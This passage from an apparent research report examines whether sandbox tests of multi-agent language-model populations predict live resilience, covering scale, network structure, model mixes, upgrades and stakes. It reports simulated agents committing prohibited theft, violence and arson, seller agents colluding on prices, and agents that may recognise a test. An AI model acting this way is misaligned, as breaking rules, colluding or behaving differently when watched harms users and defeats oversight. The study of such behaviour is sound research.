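P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses each option with probability 0.5. If β is 2 and the split is 60/40, it joins the majority with probability 0.69.

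In a large population, the split settles where m = tanh(βm). This gives an even split if β is below 1 and a lasting majority with some dissenters if β is above 1. Complete agreement requires a chance fluctuation that removes the last dissenters, which happens quickly only if β exceeds about ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents.

For most models, β fell as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which β has fallen to ½ ln N. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, β was still above ½ ln N at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The time to reach agreement grows slowly with N below the critical size but exponentially above it, so agreement in larger groups is practically out of reach. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the critical size rose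 steeply with a model's general ability, so current models may well have much higher critical sizes.

The law also implies that if every agent updates once per round, next round's m is tanh(βm). The response slope is the slope of that curve at the usual level m*, which is β(1 − m*²).

| Majority force β | Usual share with the majority opinion | Response slope | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 99.7% | 0.03 | 1.0 rounds |
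| 2.0 | 98% | 0.17 | 1.2 rounds |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.39 | 1.7 rounds |
| 1.2 | 83% | 0.68 | 3.1 rounds |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.82 | 5.6 rounds |
| Below 1.0 | 50% | – | No majority to return to |

Suppose β is 2.0 in a sandbox of 50 agents and 1.1 in a live population of thousands. The live population would then take nearly five times as long to recover, and a quarter of its agents would dissent even in normal times. Unlike a finite-size effect, this problem gets worse as the population grows, because each agent behaves differently when it reads a longer list.

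In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that the limit comes from what the agents perceive. When three quarters of the listed agents shared an opinion, the models Itkin tested followed the majority at every list length. Only their response to weak majorities deteriorated as the lists grew. When Itkin added the totals for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling with N.

Two findings weaken the case for a limit on perception. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as lists grew longer. When Itkin asked GPT-4o which opinion was more common, without asking it to adopt one, its accuracy didn't decline as N grew. This suggests that the model could identify the majority in a long list but didn't use that information when choosing its own opinion, although Itkin counts the result as support for a limit on perception.

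The two studies also use different thresholds. Itkin defines the critical size as the point where β falls to 1 and any majority disappears, whereas De Marzo and colleagues use the point where complete agreement becomes impractical. In Itkin's tests, a DeepSeek model kept β at about 1.9 however long the list was, so Itkin gives it an infinite critical size. By De Marzo and colleagues' criterion, its limit would be about 45 agents. A larger population would settle at roughly 97% agreement, which may be enough for an operator who doesn't need unanimity.

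Whichever explanation is right, the experiment with totals implies that two populations of the same size can differ in resilience because the agents in one read a long list and the agents in the other read a summary. A sandbox should therefore give its agents information in the same form and at the same length as the live agents will receive it.

### Cheap stand-ins for large populations

Itkin mainly studies when researchers can replace language-model agents with simpler ones that cost less to run. The method is to ask a language model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, fit a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to them, and simulate any number of agents that follow the formula. The simplest version treats the whole population as one average agent. According to Itkin, whether that works depends mainly on what each agent responds to.

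If all agents respond to the same signal, such as a published price, the average is enough. The remaining error comes from random differences between agents and shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so quadrupling N halves the error. If each community has its own signal, all its members share that signal's error, and adding members doesn't cancel it. Beyond a certain point, the error then falls only if the number of communities grows. If agents respond to their neighbours, the error depends on how the agents are linked and may grow with N.

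An error floor can appear even when agents' misreadings of a signal are independent. Suppose agents work more as wages rise, but their response levels off. An agent that overestimates the wage works slightly more, while one that underestimates it works a lot less, so the average response is below the response to the average wage. In Itkin's tests, households simulated with DeepSeek responded this way when deciding whether to work. The error stopped shrinking at around 29 agents and was flat at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents. Their spending decisions followed a nearly straight line, and Itkin calculated that the error for these would keep shrinking up to about 25,000 agents.

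A small error in each round can also accumulate. Let ε be the largest error that the stand-in makes in one round, and let L be the largest factor by which the simulated dynamics can multiply an existing error from one round to the next. After T rounds, the total error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

If L is below 1, the dynamics contract, and the total error cannot exceed ε / (1 − L). If L is 1, the limit on the error grows in proportion to T, and if L is above 1, it grows exponentially. L plays much the same role as the response slope, so the maximum error is roughly the one-round error times the return time. Stand-ins are therefore least reliable for populations that recover slowly.

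For example, if the outcome is the share of agents that accept an offer, and each agent accepts with probability one half, the typical one-round error with a shared signal is 0.5/√N. If the population instead consists of 25 communities, and each misreads the signal in a way that shifts its acceptance rate by about 0.10, these shifts add an error of 0.10/√25 = 0.02 to the population average, whatever N is. If L = 0.9 and we treat the typical error as the largest, the limit on the total error is ten times the one-round error.

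| Number of agents | One-round error, shared signal | Limit on total error | One-round error, 25 communities | Limit on total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.054 | 0.54 |
| 2,500 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.20 |

The stand-in for 10,000 agents is accurate to within five percentage points with a shared signal, but with communities the error could be as large as 20 points even for a million agents. The actual error may be much smaller, because these limits are calculated as if every round's error went in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, but a community that misreads the signal in the same way every round can come close to the limit. If L were 1.05 instead of 0.9, the limit after 50 rounds would be about 209 times the one-round error. For 10,000 agents with a shared signal,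 that is more than 1, so the limit would be useless because a share can't be wrong by more than 1.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that a classical model, in which agents average each other's opinions, predicted single steps reasonably well but predicted the wrong final state. So a stand-in that matches individual decisions may still mispredict how the population recovers.

Itkin is an independent researcher and the study's only author, so the rule needs replication. Itkin applied it to eight published simulations, including an economy, a social network and an epidemic, mostly using decisions from DeepSeek. In a separate test with 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies, the main pattern held in 12. But the populations in that test, which had up to 3,200 agents, made decisions using fitted formulas, not a language model. Itkin published the predictions together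 with the results, so outsiders can't confirm which came first. The tests mainly concern averages such as spending and infections, and they don't show how well stand-ins predict recovery from a shock.

### Sparse links and well-connected agents

Larger systems are rarely fully connected. An agent might talk to all of 20 others, but in a population of 10,000 it will probably deal with only a few. Passaro and colleagues placed Flint and colleagues' simulated agents on four kinds of network, with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In one, every agent could meet every other. In the sparsest, each agent had exactly four partners, chosen at random. In the other two, some agents had more partners than others, and one of these networks included hubs with up to 100 partners in a population of 10,000.

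The network usually didn't change which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the other word won on the sparsest network, and this reversal became more consistent as the population grew. Testing a larger population in a fully connected sandbox would not have shown the reversal.

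Sparse links had a greater effect on speed. For three of the four models, agreement took longest on the sparsest network. With QwQ and 10,000 agents, it took up to 12 times as long as in the fully connected population. It took at most 1.8 times as long when each agent had 16 partners, and at most 5% longer when each had 256. These are times to reach agreement from scratch, so they are only indirect evidence about recovery, but they suggest that a fully connected sandbox is a poor guide to timing when live agents have only a few regular partners.

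Sparse links can also make agreement possible. Large, fully connected Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old", but populations of every size did on the sparsest network. The effect vanished when the researchers reshuffled the agents' partners before each encounter, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. A sandbox that pairs agents at random would not show this effect, even if each agent had the right number of partners.

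The table compares the median critical mass in populations of 10,000 when the committed agents are in random positions. The favoured word is the one that usually wins in a fully connected population.

| Model | Replacing the favoured word, fully connected | Same, four partners each | Replacing the other word, fully connected | Same, four partners each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
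| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In most of these cases, a test on a fully connected population would overstate resilience, by more than a factor of two for Phi-4. Llama was an exception, because sparse links made its favoured word harder to replace. This also helps explain why *Network Topology Does Not Matter* found that standard measures of connectivity fail to predict where a population of language-model agents ends up. The network matters in Passaro and colleagues' simulations, but its effect depends on the model, so connectivity alone isn't enough to predict the outcome.

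The position of the committed agents mattered even more. On the network with hubs, the median critical mass was 16% when the committed agents were in random positions, 35% when they had the fewest partners, and 3% when they were the hubs. A fully connected sandbox can't show this difference, because all of its agents are equally connected. An operator with a few central agents, such as orchestrators, should test the failure or corruption of those agents separately.

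All of these populations ran on a single model, and a mixture of models could shift the thresholds again.

### Checking for a plateau

A researcher can test whether population size matters by repeating the experiment at several sizes and checking whether the result levels off. Each size should be a constant multiple of the one before, because going from 1,000 agents to 1,020 reveals almost nothing. Suppose two designs give the following return times, in rounds.

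| Number of agents | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,600 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

Design B looks better and less sensitive to size after tests at two sizes, but the comparison reverses after tests at four. Each fourfold increase in size adds half as much to Design A's return time as the one before, as expected if the size effect shrinks as 1/√N. If this pattern continues, the return time levels off at 10 rounds. For Design B, each increase adds three times as much as the one before. The population may be approaching a threshold, and the researcher has no basis for predicting its behaviour with 10,000 agents.

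A result that stays the same over a narrow range of population sizes may still change in larger populations. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), most agents privately opposed a policy but had been told to fit in with the group. Between 55% and 65% of them conformed in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40, with no clear trend. That justifies the study's choice of 20 agents over 40, but it is weak evidence about how 4,000 agents would behave. In the naming game, some outcomes kept changing with population size up to about 10,000 agents.

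The comparison is informative only if everything except size matches the live deployment. If live agents have five partners each, agents in every sandbox should have five partners, even when there are enough agents for more. If live agents read longer lists as the population grows, the sandbox lists should grow too. The shock should affect a fixed percentage of agents, because replacing five agents is a severe shock to a population of 25 and a trivial one to a population of 1,600. The researcher also needs enough runs at each size to keep the standard error well below the changes of interest, for example no more than about 0.2 rounds to distinguish 9.0 rounds from 9.5.

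Recording how much the results vary between runs also helps. If the average is flat but some populations recover completely while others collapse, the populations are probably still small enough for chance to determine the outcome. Larger ones might all recover or all collapse.

When the live deployment is much larger than any affordable sandbox, researchers can use stand-ins to extend the series to larger populations. They should first run stand-ins and real model calls side by side at the sizes where both are affordable, as Flint and colleagues did, and compare how each population recovers from the same shock. If the two recover differently at 100 agents, researchers have no reason to trust the stand-ins at 10,000.

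## Differences in model mix and version

A sandbox usually runs every agent on the same model, as CIVA did. A live population with many owners will probably run on several models, and the owners will replace them at different times. Whether a mixed population recovers can depend on how its agents respond to other models. Researchers don't learn this by testing each model in a separate population, where agents respond only to copies of themselves.

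### Two models that recover alone but not together

Suppose again that each faulty message reaches one randomly chosen agent, but that agents now run one of two models, A and B. An agent that reads a faulty message produces an average of 0.5 new ones if the message came from its own model and 1.6 if it came from the other model, perhaps because unfamiliar wording makes an error look like independent confirmation. In a sandbox with only A or only B, the response slope is 0.5 and the return time is two rounds.

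Now mix the models in equal numbers. Let a and b be the numbers of faulty messages that A agents and B agents send in one round. Half of all messages reach an A agent, so the numbers in the next round are

a′ = 0.5 × (0.5a + 1.6b) = 0.25a + 0.80b

b′ = 0.5 × (1.6a + 0.5b) = 0.80a + 0.25b.

Adding the two lines shows that the total is multiplied by 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05 every round. This factor is the leading eigenvalue of the pair of equations, and it gives the growth per round for a mixture, as the response slope does for a single model. After ten rounds, 100 faulty messages grow to 163 in the mixture but fall to about 0.1 in either model alone.

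A mixture can also steady a model that is unstable alone. If the models' responses to themselves are r and q, and each responds to the other with c, an even mixture has the leading eigenvalue

¼ × [ r + q + √((r − q)² + 4c²) ].

Suppose A has a slope of 1.2 alone, B has a slope of 0.4 alone, and c is 0.3. A never recovers alone, but the mixture has an eigenvalue of 0.65, which gives a return time of about three rounds. Two models that each have a slope of 1.2 alone can also form a stable mixture, as when c is 0.4 and the eigenvalue is 0.80.

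With four models, there are 16 responses to measure, because each model can respond to itself and to the other three. Single-model tests cover only four of these. In one such test, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits a classical model of opinion averaging to groups of five identical agents. Groups running on DeepSeek V3 followed the classical model closely, while groups running on Mistral Large deviated most, probably because they were more susceptible to their peers. These results don't show how a Mistral agent would respond to a DeepSeek agent. Message logs don't show this either, because they record which agents could read which others' messages. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this exposure from the influence that each agent actually has on another.

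### Mixed groups in games and markets

In the game used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund holds less than 120 units at the end, the agents risk losing whatever they kept. Groups running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, because nearly every agent paid 2 units per round. Groups running on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B almost never reached it, because most of their agents paid nothing in the last round.

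When a Qwen agent replaced one agent in an all-Gemini group, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Six agents who pay 2 per round collect exactly the 120 they need, so one missed payment leaves them at 118. Groups running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 paid slightly more than necessary and could withstand the same replacement. All-Gemini groups succeeded in 100% of games and all-Claude groups in 98%, so ranking the models by those rates would have put the more fragile group first. A single agent running on xAI's Grok 4.20, which tends to overpay, was enough to make most groups with five Qwen agents succeed.

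Single-model tests were more informative about mixed markets in the simulations of Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, prices settled in 19 of 20 runs for Gemini, 19 for Claude, 14 for DeepSeek and none for GPT. Markets that mixed two of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek settled in 14 to 20 runs. Markets with two GPT sellers settled in at most three runs, and markets with one seller per model settled in five. So the instability of GPT-only markets carried over to markets that mixed GPT with other models.

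The level of profits was harder to predict. Markets with only Gemini sellers captured 72% of the extra profit that a cartel could earn, and markets with only DeepSeek sellers captured 24%. An even mixture of the two captured 73%, although averaging would predict 48%. Testing every pair would not have predicted the result for all four models either. The six pairs averaged 36%, but the four-model market captured 2%, with an uncertainty range from −29% to 28%. This result is a reason to doubt the two-model calculation's assumption that A's response to B doesn't depend on which other models are present.

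Diversity among agents can be stabilizing or destabilizing, depending on how the agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that collusive prices fell from 22% to 10% above the competitive level when sellers differed in patience. But collusion became more stable when a larger model competed with a smaller one, because one led and the other followed.

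Researchers can still predict the behavior of a group that mixes models once they have data from it. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied a group of 64 agents, half running on an OpenAI model and half on a DeepSeek model, that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. A simple formula, fitted on some questions, predicted the agents' next opinions on other questions with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 82%, where guessing would give 50%. It worked about equally well for both models. Accuracy fell to 67 to 70% when the formula predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions.

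### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared single-model and mixed populations over a longer period. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could trade, vote on rules and use more than 120 tools. Agents died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but agents could still commit them. Four towns ran on one model each. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

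| Town | Survivors out of ten | Violations per 100 actions, alone | Violations per 100 actions by the same model in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 3 | – | – |

Only three agents in the mixed town survived. If every agent had fared as its model did alone, the five Claude and Gemini agents would have survived. The survivors passed a proposal to create a new agent, but the new agent never appeared.

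Grok's behaviour changed most clearly, and Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. There are other possible explanations. The Grok town died out within four days, so its violation rate describes only the opening days of a collapse. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed most of their violations. Claude's change amounts to three violations in 8,168 actions.

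The study's towns had only ten agents each, and the company that built the platform ran the experiment. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report figures from one representative run of each. They did not report any deliberate shocks, so the number of survivors is not a recovery rate. The study is best read as a demonstration that a model's behaviour can depend on the other models around it, and it cannot reliably show how large that effect is.

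Repeated runs would make such results more reliable, but only for the models tested. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same world of 50 agents ten times and found that 32 of 37 measures were stable across the runs. Pairs of agents that expressed similar, strong emotions or traits when they first met were more likely to keep talking. This pattern did not appear in ten worlds running on another model, Llama 4 Scout.

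### Personas are a poor substitute for different models

Researchers often create variety among agents that run on the same model by giving them different personas. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested how much of the variety in live populations this misses. Roytburg and Ippolito simulated a social network whose agents had personas taken from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents, and rotated which model played which persona. They calculated how much of the variation in comments per post the model and the persona each explained.

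| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Posts by agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments, while posts by agents running on Magistral-Small, a Mistral model, attracted few. Part of the increase in the table may come from the choice of models, because every four-model network included both of these models, but only one in ten of the possible pairs did. However, gpt-oss-20b's own advantage over random mixing also nearly doubled between the three-model and four-model networks.

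These figures measure attention rather than recovery, but attention affects how faults spread. If agents reply more often to one model, that model's agents become something like the hubs in Passaro and colleagues' networks, where a committed 3% of agents could overturn a convention. A single-model sandbox would not create these hubs, whatever personas it used. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) supports the same conclusion for opinions. Assigning social roles made agents change their minds more often, but mixing models moved the group's consensus much further.

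### Different models can share the same errors

Operators often mix models so that one will catch another's mistakes. How well this works depends on how often both models make the same mistake. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured shared error among 15 models on five sets of true and false claims. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another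 method, the share was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The formula helps explain why. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. If one model has accepted a false claim, the probability that the other will too is 0.20 if their errors are independent, 0.41 if the correlation is 0.26, and 0.49 if it is 0.36. If every faulty message reaches two agents, and each agent that accepts it passes it on once, the response slopes are 0.40, 0.82 and 0.98. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by using a checker from a different family would therefore cut the return time from about 42 rounds to 5. But if that checker accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the advantage disappears. These slopes are probably too low, because errors that several agents have already accepted are likely to be the most persuasive.

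Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of test questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. An upgrade could therefore make each agent more accurate but its remaining errors harder for other agents to catch.

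### The path through an upgrade

An owner who upgrades agents gradually creates every mixture of the old and new versions along the way. Suppose the versions behave like models A and B in the first example, with a slope of 0.5 alone and a response of 1.6 to each other. If a share p of agents runs on the new version, the leading eigenvalue is

0.25 + √( 0.0625 + 2.31 p(1 − p) ).

| Share on the new version | Leading eigenvalue | Return time |
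|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 10% or 90% | 0.77 | 4.3 rounds |
| 20% or 80% | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 30% or 70% | 0.99 | 100 rounds |
| 40% or 60% | 1.04 | No recovery |
| 50% | 1.05 | No recovery |

Separate tests of the old and new versions would both look reassuring, but the population can't recover while the new version's share is between about 32% and 68%. If the upgrade proceeds steadily over 100 rounds, a fault present when the share reaches 32% grows about 3.3-fold by the time the share reaches 68%. If the upgrade takes 500 rounds, the fault grows about 400-fold. By then it may have pushed the population into a different regime, and completing the upgrade may not bring the population back.

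Companies often release software to a few users first so that they can stop if something goes wrong. A gradual release helps with agents only if someone measures recovery during the rollout. The return time rises from 2 rounds to 11 by the time a fifth of the agents have changed, which is a clear warning that error rates on an ordinary day might not show.

The response of 1.6 is an invented figure. An operator can't assume that two versions of one model will respond to each other much as each responds to copies of itself, although they may well do so. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that closely related versions of a model can produce systematically different group behaviour.

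### When updates outpace recovery

A sandbox estimate describes a population near its usual state. A model update can change that state, and the population takes time to reach the new one. The estimate therefore applies only if the return time is much shorter than the interval between updates. If CIVA's unmodified community really had a return time of 67 days, it would have covered only 36% of the distance to its new usual state after a month, when the next update might arrive.

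If the usual state moves steadily by v per round, the population eventually trails it by

lag = v × return time.

The population can tip into another regime if it lags behind a change by more than the deviation it can absorb, even though it would have been stable had the change paused at any point. Scientists call this rate-induced tipping.

Suppose an upgrade raises the share of requests that agents should pass to a specialist from 20% to 50%. The agents learn from each other's practice, with a return time of ten rounds. If the actual share falls more than 12 percentage points behind the target, unhandled work accumulates faster than the agents can clear it. When the upgrade is spread over 100 rounds, the target rises by 0.3 points per round, and the agents trail it by at most 3 points. When it is spread over 20 rounds, the target rises by 1.5 points per round, and the lag passes 12 points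 in the 16th round. Spreading this upgrade over at least 25 rounds keeps the lag within 12 points.

An operator thus has reason to upgrade gradually when adjustment is slow, but quickly when a mixture of old and new versions is unstable. Testing intermediate mixtures and the planned upgrade speed in the sandbox can show which concern matters more.

In a marketplace with 500 owners who each update every 90 days, five or six updates occur on an average day, so there is no quiet interval in which to wait for recovery. The relevant comparison is then between the return time and how fast the whole model mix is changing.

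### How much behaviour changes between versions

Recent evidence suggests that a new version can change an agent's judgements more than a new prompt does. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked successive versions of several models to review the same scientific papers. Without an instruction on how strict to be, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, they accepted 92% and 12%. Across the prompt and software changes tested, a single version's acceptance rate moved by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

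Prompt changes can still have large effects on particular models. In the same study, a shorter system prompt lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate to 57% but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, while Gemini's stayed at 20.0. Changes to tools also matter, as the accuracy losses in *AgentRobustBench* showed.

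Operators don't always know when a model has changed, because a provider can update its weights, safety rules or servers while customers continue to use the same address (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Kirgis et al. that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

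*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an even more abrupt change. A measure of how strongly a GPT-4o evaluator shaped other agents' preferences averaged 1.18 in May 2026 and was zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The paper attributes the drop to a silent update, which is possible, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros. It is also only a single case.

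In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that could run without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

Providers also retire old versions. Akkil and colleagues warn that others can reproduce their experiment exactly only while the four companies still offer the same models. An operator whose model is retired can no longer switch back to it or repeat the original sandbox test.

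*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) suggests that no quick check works in general for identifying the cases that an update will make worse. One signal, based on the probability the model assigned to its answers, scored 0.80 on a coding test for the upgrade from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but 0.59 on the same test for the next upgrade, to Qwen3. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

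### Inheriting a predecessor's memory

An agent usually keeps its records when its model is upgraded. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that a memory store can accumulate for months or years while the models that use it change much sooner, and that a new model may interpret notes differently from the model that wrote them.

The new model may also pick up old habits from those notes. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents a series of linked shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks and switched models partway through. With its own history, a larger Qwen model checked its purchases and mentioned the budget more often than a smaller one. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. Models also performed worse after inheriting a weaker model's history and better after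 inheriting a stronger one's, even when both histories contained the same successes and failures.

Summarizing the history reduced this transfer of habits but did not always improve scores. When the larger Qwen model took over from the smaller one, summaries raised its average score from 23.7 to 29.9, which was still below its score with its own history. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, summaries lowered its score from 28.6 to 14.7.

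Alisch and colleagues found that memory can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. They swapped memories between agents with ordinary personas and one with a strongly authoritarian persona. On a set of personality measures, the swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor. All 20 pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, so the figure might be quite different for less extreme cases.

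Upgraded agents inherit the memories of the old version, so a sandbox that starts the new version with an empty memory tests a different population from the one that will exist after the upgrade. Copying live memories into the sandbox would be better, but the estimate may still not last, because the agents will gradually replace inherited records with their own. The population's response slope could keep changing for weeks after every agent has moved to the new version.

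### When to measure again

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing after every change to models, document indexes, tools or policies. It proposes a simple measure of how far behaviour has changed:

D is the share of test requests on which the old and new versions take different actions, such as answering, declining or asking a person.

Some disagreement is noise. In the 2023 study, answers from the same version disagreed on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, depending on the model. If 7% is usual, a D of 9% is weak evidence of a change with 200 test requests but good evidence with 2,000. *RADE* notes that D misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

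Test requests for resilience should include faulty messages written by every model in the live mix. Suppose two models, A and B, are mixed evenly, and each has a slope of 0.5 when tested alone and 1.3 when responding to the other. This gives an eigenvalue of 0.90 and a return time of 10 rounds. If an update then raises only A's response to B, from 1.3 to 1.6, the eigenvalue rises to 0.97 and the return time to about 35 rounds, yet a test of A alone would still give 0.5. B's owners would also be less protected although they had changed nothing, so another owner's update can be a reason to measure again.

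Repeating the full shock experiment after every change would take a lot of resources. Operators can use fewer by first testing copies of individual agents and recalculating the eigenvalue from their responses. If the eigenvalue could have moved by a substantial part of the remaining margin, which is one ninth for a return time of 10 rounds, they should repeat the full experiment. They should also repeat it when the live model mix moves outside the range that the sandbox covered.

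*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. When a provider releases a new version, the operator suspends the affected agent, discards its old baseline and restores the agent only after it passes a new test. This is reasonable for one agent in a sensitive role. But if 40% of a population runs on the updated model, suspending all those agents at once would itself be a severe shock. The operator could instead keep them on the old version during testing, if the provider still offers it.

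Since providers don't announce every change, operators also need to run the cheap test on a fixed schedule. The interval should be much shorter than the time in which a fault could do serious damage. If agents complete a round every minute, faults in a mixture with an eigenvalue of 1.05 double about every 14 minutes, so a weekly test would be far too late.

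## Real stakes and agents that recognise a test

A sandbox can match the live population's size, models and memories and still differ from it because almost nothing depends on the outcome. The phrase "real stakes" covers three things: what an agent's prompt says it can gain or lose, what its owner can actually gain or lose, and whether the agent treats its surroundings as real. Two purchasing agents might both have instructions to protect a $500 budget, though one budget is fictional and the other comes from the owner's savings. Either agent could conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it is in a test.

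### Rewards that exist only in a prompt

Economists faced a similar problem when they began to study markets in the laboratory. In the 1970s, Vernon Smith set out a solution called the induced-value method. An experimenter tells a buyer that each unit of an imaginary good is worth $5 and pays the buyer the difference between $5 and the price. A buyer who gets a unit for $3 takes home $2, so the good has a known value even though it doesn't exist. The method works if participants want more money, their pay depends on their choices, and the pay outweighs other motives, such as boredom or a wish to please the experimenter.

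A language-model agent doesn't receive the payoff described in its prompt. Whether the description still influences its choices as a real payment would depends on the model. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people do in standard economic games and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, came closer to maximizing its payoff.

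Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how a whole population responds to such payoffs, and published the predictions and decision rules before running the experiment. Twenty agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a row. Position 0 was the target and paid a bonus γ. A competing reward rose by g with each step away from the target, to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents also earned a little for sharing a position with their neighbours. The theory under test predicted a smooth response, with

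average distance from the target proportional to V × g / γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. Qian tried nine combinations of g and γ, with eight runs of each.

The agents' behaviour changed abruptly depending on whether the bonus exceeded the peak reward. In the three combinations where it did, all 20 agents stood on the target in every measured round. In the other six, their average position was between 10.2 and 12.0. With a bonus of 18, raising the peak reward from 3.0 to 8.4 had no effect, but after raising it to 24, most runs ended near the peak. A team that had tested only the two lower values might have concluded that stakes don't matter. The experiment did not test the formula, which assumes that agents stay spread out, because these agents always bunched together.

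Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs settled near the peak and one near the target. In a follow-up that Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus to 6.5 had no useful effect, while cutting g from 0.7 to 0.2 moved all eight runs to the target. Qian did not shock the populations, so these results are not recovery rates, but they suggest that a resilience estimate made at one level of stakes may hold unchanged at another or fail completely, with little in between.

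The result comes from one model and a very simple game in which agents can read the payoffs. In an earlier version with a much smaller model, the agents stayed scattered almost at random whatever the payoffs were. A team that saves money by running its sandbox on a weak model could therefore miss the effect of stakes.

Recovery also depends on whether losses carry over, as Qian's betting markets show. Two agents with identical information should have ended with equal wealth, but in two of the four runs that could be scored they did not. An agent that bet everything on the wrong outcome had nothing left to bet, so it could not recover from a single unlucky round. If a sandbox refills every agent's balance after each round, the same agent appears to recover at once.

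### Owners with something to lose

Paying the owners is easier than paying the agents. Researchers could apply Smith's method to owners by giving each participant an agent and a private value for the goods it buys, then paying the participant according to the result. They could also let participants step in after a shock.

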